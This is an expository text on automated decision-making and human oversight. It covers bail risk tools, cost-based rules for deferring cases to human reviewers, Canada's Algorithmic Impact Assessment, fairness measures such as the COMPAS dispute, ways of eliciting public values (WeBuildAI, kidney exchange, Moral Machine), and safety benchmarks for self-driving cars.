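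Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often (75.5% of the time, against 69.9% for those who did not), but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation alone had decided each case. In 89 (9.4%) of the cases decided without the score, the judge set cash bail and the score favoured release, so nobody could observe the outcome of release. The researchers therefore calculated results for the best and worst possible outcomes in such cases. Even with that allowance, the score alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble than the judges did. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, made more of these same errors than the judge when it received the same facts. It is far behind current models, so its result is weak evidence about them.

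The two bail studies are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on a huge set of local cases and could hold the jailing rate fixed. In Wisconsin, the software recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the recommendations, set it in 25%. Those recommendations came from a formula that combined the scores with the county's tolerance for risk, and a different cut-off might have removed some of the unnecessary bail. A court therefore has to test the particular tool, with its cut-off, on its own cases to find out whether it would improve the court's decisions.

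The answer also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable to the score alone if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. When the comparison is with a new violent crime, the threshold falls to 0.35. Below these thresholds, the results were inconclusive.

### Splitting the work by cost

A deployer can automate the cases where the software's confidence is high and defer the rest to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when machines that read printed characters should defer, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

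Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive, for example that a mammogram shows cancer. If the software answers "no", it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it answers "yes", the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Sending the case to a reviewer costs the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The software should decide when

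min(*p* × miss cost, (1 − *p*) × false alarm cost) ≤ review cost + reviewer's expected error cost.

Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Human review carries an average loss of 0.15 per case, made up of 0.05 for the review itself and 0.10 for the reviewer's errors. If *p* is the probability that the correct answer is "yes", automatically answering "no" has an expected loss of 10*p*, which is no worse than review when *p* is at most 0.015. Automatically answering "yes" has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is no worse than review when *p* is at least 0.85. A person should decide the cases in between.

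| Probability that the case is positive | Cost if software answers "no" | Cost if software answers "yes" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 | Software answers "no" |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Software answers "yes" |

The two cut-offs are very asymmetrical because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A case with a 5% chance of cancer still goes to a radiologist, even though "no" would be right 19 times out of 20.

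The rule simplifies by treating every review as equally good. Some cases are harder for reviewers than others, and these are often hard for the software too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the software to take this into account, so that it defers to the reviewer only where the reviewer is likely to do better. The 0.10 is also an assumption that a deployer has to check, since real reviewers may make far more serious errors.

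The deployer sets the costs, but other people bear some of them. In D'Amour's lending example, a default hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. Suppose a platform that locks accounts for fraud counts only its own losses. It leaves out most of the courier's loss and puts the cost of a false alarm at 0.1 instead of 1. No case then reaches a reviewer, because one of the automatic answers always costs less than the 0.15 for a review. Even with correct arithmetic, the software locks every account with more than about a 1% chance of fraud, and the great majority of people just above that threshold are honest.

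**When the probabilities are wrong.** The rule also requires *p* to be well calibrated, which means that about 1% of the cases the software scores at 1% really are positive. If 4% are positive instead, the software still clears them at a calculated cost of 0.10 per case, but the true cost is 0.40. Over 100,000 such exams, it misses 4,000 cancers instead of the expected 1,000, and the total cost is 40,000, compared with 15,000 for review. Similarly, if only 70% of the cases scored at 90% are positive, automatic "yes" answers cost 0.30 each, twice as much as review.

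Moving a system to a new setting can be enough to make it this badly calibrated. Software calibrated in a breast screening programme where 1 exam in 200 shows cancer might be installed in a clinic where 1 in 50 does. If cancers look the same in both places, and so do healthy breasts, about 4% of the clinic exams that the software scores at a 1% chance of cancer will show cancer.

Testing calibration near the lower cut-off takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated system scores 1,000 exams at 1%, about 10 of them should be cancers, but chance could fairly easily produce 15, and 1.5% is the rate at which automation stops being worthwhile. With 10,000 exams, the same rates give 100 and 150 cancers, and chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. Selective labels make the problem worse, since a platform that locks an account may never find out whether the courier was honest.

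### Canada's assessment

Few deployers can quantify every cost. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* instead requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software in decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests.

The directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so it covers decision support too. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers software that filters job applicants' résumés or scores a transaction for fraud, even if an official makes the final decision, but not a simple check that an applicant is at least 18 if the regulations clearly set that age. The directive applies to roughly 97 institutions but not to the Canada Revenue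 Agency, and it exempts national security systems.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, works as follows:

1. At the start of design, the project team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, effects on people 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.
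2. The team answers 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risks, worth up to 77 points. They cover matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy.
3. If the team earns at least 80% of those 77 points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. Otherwise the risk score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets one of four impact levels, and the level sets the department's duties.
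5. The team repeats the assessment before launch, to check that it matches the system they actually built, and publishes the result. The department must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The 2023 text of the directive attached these duties to the levels:

| Level and impact | Score | Who may decide | Outside review | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
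| I, little or none | 0–25% | Software alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software alone | At least one expert | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A department can also meet the review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level I requires no training, while Level IV requires recurring courses and checks that they are completed. At Level I, a department must publish a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person refused. At every level, departments must get legal advice, test for bias, monitor the system and tell people how to challenge a decision. The government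 amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

In a hypothetical example, a department wants software to approve or refuse emergency help with rent. The team scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 30 for effects on people and 27 for data, a total of 92 out of 169, or 54%. It earns 60 of the 77 points for reducing risk, or 78%, which is just too low to qualify for the discount. At 54%, the system is at Level III, so an official must make the final decision on each application.

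Now suppose the team consults one more group and gains 2 points. It then has 62 of 77 points, or 80.5%, so the tool cuts the risk score to 78.2. That is 46% of the maximum, which drops the system to Level II. The software may now refuse people rent support on its own, although a wrongful refusal would hurt a tenant just as much as before. Any project with an initial score between 51% and about 59% can drop a level this way.

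The weights are open to question too. A system with the maximum score for both its effects on people and its type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would score 36% and be placed at Level II. No real system would score zero elsewhere, but the example shows that grave consequences alone do not trigger the requirement for a human decision. The Secretariat also tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about precautions, since a team gets no credit for what it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it gives a system a lower risk score when the team doesn't know the answer.

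The people who want the system usually fill in the form. Publication and outside review give others a chance to object, and the Secretariat has changed the scoring over the years. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat's staff called the process a work in progress. A department can proceed with a project whatever its score, but at Level IV the Treasury Board must approve it and an official must take the final decision.

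### Decisions that should stay human

Under the cost rule, any decision becomes a candidate for automation once the software is accurate and cheap enough. Some critics argue that, for certain decisions, accuracy and low cost are not sufficient reasons to consider automation.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues objected to software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about them based on that prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential uses, including tools that predict reoffending, child maltreatment and dropping out of college. They argued that the same seven objections applied to all eight.

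Several of the objections concern accuracy. Developers often predict a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes, and social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Better data might weaken these objections, but others would apply even if the predictions were perfect. A tool may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but if she has no way of getting there and a bus ticket would solve the problem, jail is a poor response. People also need a way to contest a decision, and providing one uses up much of the savings that justified the software. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful before anyone deploys it.

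This argument does not cover automated decisions that depend on detecting something already present, as when mammography software looks for a tumour or a robotaxi brakes for a child in the road.

The Partnership on AI took a similar position on jail in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (2019). The report set ten requirements for these tools and found that most were largely unmet. For example, the tools should measure what they are meant to measure and state how confident each prediction is, and courts should train the people who use them and keep enough data for defendants to challenge a score. Between 30 and 40 partner organisations contributed, though the Partnership cautioned that the report did not represent the views of any one of them.

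As a general principle, the Partnership advised against using the tools alone to decide to detain someone or keep them detained. It also reported that many experts believe nobody can justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Meeting the ten requirements would answer the technical complaints but would not satisfy those experts, who think a person facing jail is owed a hearing from someone who can listen, whatever the tools' error rate.

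Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) apply the idea more widely in *AI and Human Oversight*, writing that AI should support but not replace professional judgement in healthcare and criminal justice because algorithms may not fully capture ethical complexity, accountability and human dignity. They give little argument for this, and one of their examples is questionable. They recommend that a physician review the findings of software that screens for diabetic eye disease, but US regulators had already authorised IDx-DR to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. Patients with no eye specialist nearby may otherwise get no screening.

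Grove and Meehl (1996) defended statistical decisions against the complaint that group statistics can't tell us anything about an individual. They answered that experts also judge individuals by their experience of earlier cases, only less openly. Defenders also argue that insisting on human judgement can deprive people of their liberty. If the New York simulation is even roughly right, judges jailed many people who would have come back to court. The Wisconsin trial weakens this second argument, because the software there would have been harsher than the human decision-makers, but another tool might do better.

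A compromise is to automate only the answers that favour the person. Software could release low-risk defendants or approve clear benefit claims, and a person would handle anything that might end in jail or refusal. Vara's software already works roughly like this, because it can clear a mammogram alone but cannot diagnose cancer alone. The compromise would save work and meet the demand for a hearing before detention. But reviewers who know that the software has already approved the easy cases may treat everyone left as suspect.

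Software that completes a task also differs from software that governs people. A robotaxi clearly completes a task, but bail is harder to classify, because each decision is both a small, repeated task and an exercise of the state's power to lock someone up. A legislature that let software decide bail cases one at a time could hand over much of that power without ever voting to be governed by AI.

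## Building in the ethics and preferences of affected people

A deployer makes a value judgement when it decides how serious each kind of error is, and affected people may not share that judgement. Some engineers make these judgements using a design process that turns people's values into requirements. Others ask people to decide sample cases and fit a model to their answers.

### From values to requirements

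The best-known design process for this is IEEE 7000-2021, a standard that the engineering association IEEE developed between 2016 and 2021. Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group, and Till Winkler, who was a member, described it in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). An organisation that adopts the standard must set aside time and money for the work. It also appoints a "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering and guides the rest of the team.

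For the delivery platform's fraud software, the process might go like this:

1. The team describes the system and its setting, and identifies the people it affects. Here they include couriers, customers, restaurants and the staff who investigate fraud.
2. The team and representatives of those people answer three questions. What good and harm would the system do if many people used it or were subject to it? How would it change their character over time? Which of the team's own principles does it threaten? A courier might mention unpaid rent in answer to the first and, in answer to the second, a habit of accepting unsafe jobs for fear of cancelling. An engineer might answer the third with the principle that nobody should be punished unheard.
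3. The team groups the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and the qualities that serve each one. "Secure income" could be a core value, with "honest couriers keep their accounts" and "quick correction of mistakes" as two of its qualities. The team then adds whatever the law and the philosophical literature contain that nobody mentioned, such as a right to contest the decision.
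4. Executives and representatives rank the core values. Suppose they put secure income first.
5. The team turns each quality into a requirement that someone can test: "When investigators examine 500 randomly chosen locks each month, no more than 10 turn out to involve an honest courier."
6. The team looks for threats to each requirement and designs a control against each threat. A restaurant that closes early cancels its orders, which could push an honest courier over the threshold, so the software ignores cancellations by restaurants. Some requirements depend on management instead of code. Quick correction, for instance, requires enough investigators at weekends.
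7. The team records the whole chain, from core value to control, in a numbered "Value Register", and checks after launch whether the system delivers the values.

For a high-risk system, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

Whether a team starts with a list of values or with the people affected influences which values it finds. Spiekermann and Winkler described students in Vienna who analysed a location-tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop. One group had read a list of widely accepted values, including privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who mostly wanted help from the staff and cared less about privacy if they got that help.

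Privacy could still move back above helpfulness in step 4, because the ranking takes account of existing ethical guidelines, legal duties and the organisation's refusal to use people merely as a means. The process can thus override what affected people say they prefer. That seems reasonable here, because a customer who wants help finding a coat may not know what else a shop can do with a record of her movements.

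The evidence that the process works comes mainly from case studies by people who helped to develop it. In one, students examining a Viennese telemedicine start-up listed 54 possible harms and 63 benefits. These lists don't show that any patient was better off, and Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledged in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) that it is difficult to measure how ethical a system is. The process is also demanding. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said he would use it again, but that it changed 80–85% of how one designs a system.

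Like NIST's risk framework, the standard lets the platform set the number in step 5, so the couriers' protection depends on how much influence their representatives have.

### A food charity's voting models

Affected people can also set a trade-off directly. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops call the charity when they have surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. Dispatchers often chose whoever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

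The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, size, time since their last donation and a few other factors. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people completed both exercises and compared the two models without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the model learned from their choices, and five preferred the one based on their own rules.

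When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. With 10 options, a model's first choice gets 9 points, its second gets 8, and its last gets none. Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were only three staff members, each had more than eight times as many votes as a donor.

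Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

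Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality to 32, so the first two rows are limited evidence that the participants' values had an effect. The poverty figure is better evidence, because random choice would not have favoured poorer areas.

This was a simulation, and the charity had not yet used the software in its daily work. The software also left the decision to a dispatcher, who received a list of 12 suggestions and, when busy, might still pick the convenient one. The people who eat the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

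The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member's handwritten rules favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs of options she favoured short drives, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She kept the model based on her choices. Another participant kept his handwritten rules even though they predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

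### How the voting rule changes the result

A different way of combining the rankings could have produced different deliveries. Suppose four of seven groups rank three options A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A.

| Option | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10 |
| C | 0 | 4 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 |

Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks A, the majority's choice, while the Borda count picks B, which benefits from being nobody's last choice. A charity that depends on the goodwill of all its volunteers and donors might sensibly prefer B, but the four groups could fairly object that a minority had beaten them.

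The result also depends on who draws up the list of options. Without C, A beats B four to three under both rules. Adding C, which no group ranks first, makes B the Borda winner.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and robust to errors in estimating people's rankings. Several participants liked it, but some found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen it themselves.

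### Weights for kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is medically incompatible. Kidney exchanges arrange swaps so that each patient receives a kidney from someone else's donor. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's moral judgements to break these ties.

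They first asked 100 people online which characteristics of a patient the policy should and should not take into account. Age, behaviour that affects health, and general health were the most popular. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting types of patient.

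The researchers converted the 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that treats each choice as a contest. If two patients have scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, the model predicts that a random respondent will choose the first with probability

*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

The researchers set the score of the favourite, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, at 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the favourite over that patient 81% of the time (1 / 1.236). The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

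The adapted software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores to choose among sets of transplants of that size. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the most favoured type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured type. This difference occurred mostly among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

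The scores show how consistently people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value that patient's life. A patient with a score of 1 is not four times as important as one with 0.236. Freedman and colleagues therefore did not let the software give up any transplants to help a favoured patient. They also tried nearly equal scores in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. A real exchange using this method would therefore need to worry less about the exact scores than about which characteristics to include. They presented their work as a demonstration and said that patients, donors and medical staff would have to take part before anyone used it for real.

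### Two meanings of a fair score

People who agree that fairness should come first may still disagree about what it requires. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica checked its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

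Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Among defendants with medium or high scores in ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

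false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If two groups have different base rates, software with the same precision and miss rate for both must have a different false positive rate for each.

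Suppose the precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Others flagged, given precision of 0.6 | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

More accurate software would shrink the gap, but only perfect predictions or equal base rates would make all the measures match across groups. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which measure to equalize. A judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant will care about precision, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. A court could equalize the false positive rates by using a separate cut-off for each group, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently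 because of their race.

The base rates are also disputable. They count people the police caught, so if officers arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups. Requiring equal precision would then build that bias into the decisions.

### When a majority is not enough

A vote could choose between definitions of fairness, but a majority may want something that others consider unacceptable. The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

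A German government ethics commission had already rejected the survey's preference based on age. Its 2017 rules for automated driving prohibit distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident, but allow programming that generally reduces the number of injuries. In 2021 Germany added a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to its law on autonomous driving, so a carmaker that followed the survey on age would break the law.

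The visitors to the website were volunteers, many of them young men, and might be expected to favour the young. Even a representative survey would not answer the commission's objection, which is about what people owe each other, not how many agree. But the objection does not apply to every decision. Freedman and colleagues noted that American kidney policy already takes some account of a patient's age, partly because a younger patient may get more years from a transplant.

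The Moral Machine also left out decisions that a car makes constantly, such as how fast to drive, and focused on whom it should hit, which it rarely has to decide. The investigation into the Santa Monica crash concerned how cautiously a car should drive past a school, and a survey on that question would probably be more useful to engineers.

### Answers that change

Surveys usually ask each person a question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to make the same decisions about who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 people analysed almost always repeated their answers to easy questions, but on three controversial ones they departed from their usual answer about 13% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 were consistent on every repeated question.

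Carelessness probably doesn't explain why people sometimes broke with their usual choice, because they took longer over those answers. They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards.

If the wavering is random, much of it may cancel out in a survey of thousands, though the study did not test this. Wavering matters more for a project such as WeBuildAI, where one person's model can carry 15% of the vote.

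*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. For example, someone might ignore age up to 60 and treat it as very important after that. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

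Changing one's mind can also be a sign of progress. One volunteer in the WeBuildAI study noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size should not matter, and answered a new set of questions. Thirteen participants retrained their models this way. Giving people time, showing them what their answers imply and letting them revise can therefore produce better answers.

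### Participation without power

Researchers have involved users in designing technology since the 1960s, when Scandinavian projects gave workers a say in planning their jobs and workplaces. In this tradition, called participatory design, users are supposed to share control with designers, whereas consultation often gives them less control.

In early 2022, 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles to help set the weights for a new points system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors in the United States (Larkin 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of participants and patients 10%. Participants gave the highest priority to medically urgent patients and the lowest to patients who lived near the donor's hospital.

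The committee in charge used the answers to draft a first set of weights, but then changed its method. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) reported that a new simulator had cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The committee could now choose the outcomes it wanted and use a tool to search tens of thousands of policies for the weights that came closest to producing them, according to OPTN (2023), the network that runs the system. In September 2023 the network's board added new goals, including fewer unused kidneys. The committee was then considering extra points for patients closer to the donor, and had still not settled the weights by January 2025 (Temple, 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*).

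There are good reasons for these changes. Whether children should have shorter waits is easier to judge than whether childhood deserves a weight of 0.2, and an unused kidney helps no one. But a committee and a board made the later choices, and it is now hard to tell what influence the 431 people had.

The way people are asked for their preferences also limits their influence. Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents and people who help them with school enrolment in two neighbouring American school districts, where software assigns children to schools from the parents' ranked lists. A parent who thinks none of the schools is good enough cannot say so by ranking them. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* argues that methods based on individual preferences may even hold back social justice, because they give people no way to collectively demand something different.

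People may also stop taking part if repeated consultations bring no tangible results, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of this "participation fatigue". Partnership on AI's 2025 guidance urges companies to work closely with the people their systems affect, but a company can follow such advice and still make every decision itself.

Some projects give affected people their own tools. *Power to the People?* (2022) cites Turkopticon, which lets people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform evaluate the employers who post them. The paper also points out that refusing to take part can be a form of participation. A company that counts only the people who came to its workshop will miss those who stayed away because they objected to the system.

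### Hidden attitudes to risk

Two people can want the same outcomes and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose software must choose between a certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 900. The average losses are 10 and 9, so software that minimises the average loss takes the gamble. If its designer has it minimise the average squared loss instead, because large losses are disproportionately painful, the figures become 100 and 8,100, and it takes the certain loss. The rule for deferring cases to a reviewer also minimises average loss, so it gives large losses no weight beyond their size unless the deployer raises the penalty for the worst errors.

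*Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes a woman whose mammogram and needle biopsy were both negative, though the image was slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. She declined because she knew her family history, wanted to avoid the risks of surgery and had a second medical opinion, and 25 years later she was still free of cancer. One good outcome can't show that she was right to decline, but Paté-Cornell points out that patients seldom learn which attitude to risk a recommendation reflects, and may mistake it for a medical fact.

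Paté-Cornell proposes identifying the attitude to risk built into the software and adjusting it to match that of the person who decides. This works for the woman with the mammogram, who would bear most of the consequences herself. It is harder to apply to a driverless car. Paté-Cornell imagined a knob that would let passengers set their own tolerance for risk, and noted that it might cause liability problems. It would also let passengers set the risk for pedestrians, who would have no say.

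### Where language models get their values

A language model can make a decision from a written description even if nobody has set a weight for each factor. It first learns patterns, including moral ones, from a very large amount of text. Its developer then usually trains it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Freedman and colleagues applied to kidney patients. The language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. Finally, the deployer adds instructions, such as how strictly to treat a customer who asks for a refund.

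People subject to the decision take part in these steps only if someone invites them. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues worked with the developer Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on language and math tests.

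In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with it. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, but decided for itself which ones. Surveys like this cover a model's general behaviour. A delivery platform that wanted to know how many cancelled orders its couriers consider a fair reason to lock an account would have to ask the couriers.

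## Showing that a system is safe enough to decide

Besides asking couriers or patients what they value, a deployer needs evidence that the system will decide safely, and someone has to say how safe is enough. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defined AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Engineers can estimate the risk, but Habli argued that whether it is acceptable is a social question, which depends on who bears the risk and what else is at stake for them.

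### Compared with which human?

The usual comparison is with a person doing the same job, and Britain has had to decide which person. Its Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three possible standards for self-driving cars:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average driver

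Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard. Parliament settled this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to write principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose "equivalent" over "higher" as the safety standard, and argued that this is already above the level of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard,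 and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that could save lives. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no numerical target. British trials are too small to prove a crash rate, and crash figures become available only after the minister has had to decide. The weakness of this approach is that "careful and competent" leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The Dutch vehicle authority uses a more concrete standard for one type of system, comparing the software with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

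Developers can also simulate an ideal driver. Waymo models one who is sober and has their eyes on the danger. The company can test how such a driver would handle a particular conflict, but it cannot calculate the driver's crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

A third possibility is to compare the system with the best available alternative. For a robotaxi passenger, that might be a new car with automatic emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and still 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

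### When past performance misleads

Even when a system is compared with the right people, their past performance can be the wrong benchmark. Habli warned against judging medical software by how clinicians performed in past circumstances that were different, because that may reveal little about new situations. For example, radiologists' old error rates do not show how they will perform once software has removed the easy exams.

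The benchmark for safety also changes over time. In 1994, 1.73 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2013 the figure was 1.09, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car that only matched the 1994 rate would have had a death rate about 60% higher than the average in 2013.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. A fleet could cut total deaths while killing more cyclists, so the British draft says that self-driving cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A flaw in a fleet's software is also in every car at once, whereas one driver's bad habit affects only one car. Perhaps for this reason, some experts want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles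 at MIT, as saying that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

### How many miles prove anything

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a very dangerous car could drive a long way without one. Suppose a car kills at a rate of *R* deaths per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which for small *R* is very close to e^(−*Rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, a tester needs that probability to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

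*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*.

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This distance is *n* = −ln(0.05)/*R*, where −ln(0.05) is about 3 and *R* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. By 2016, Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

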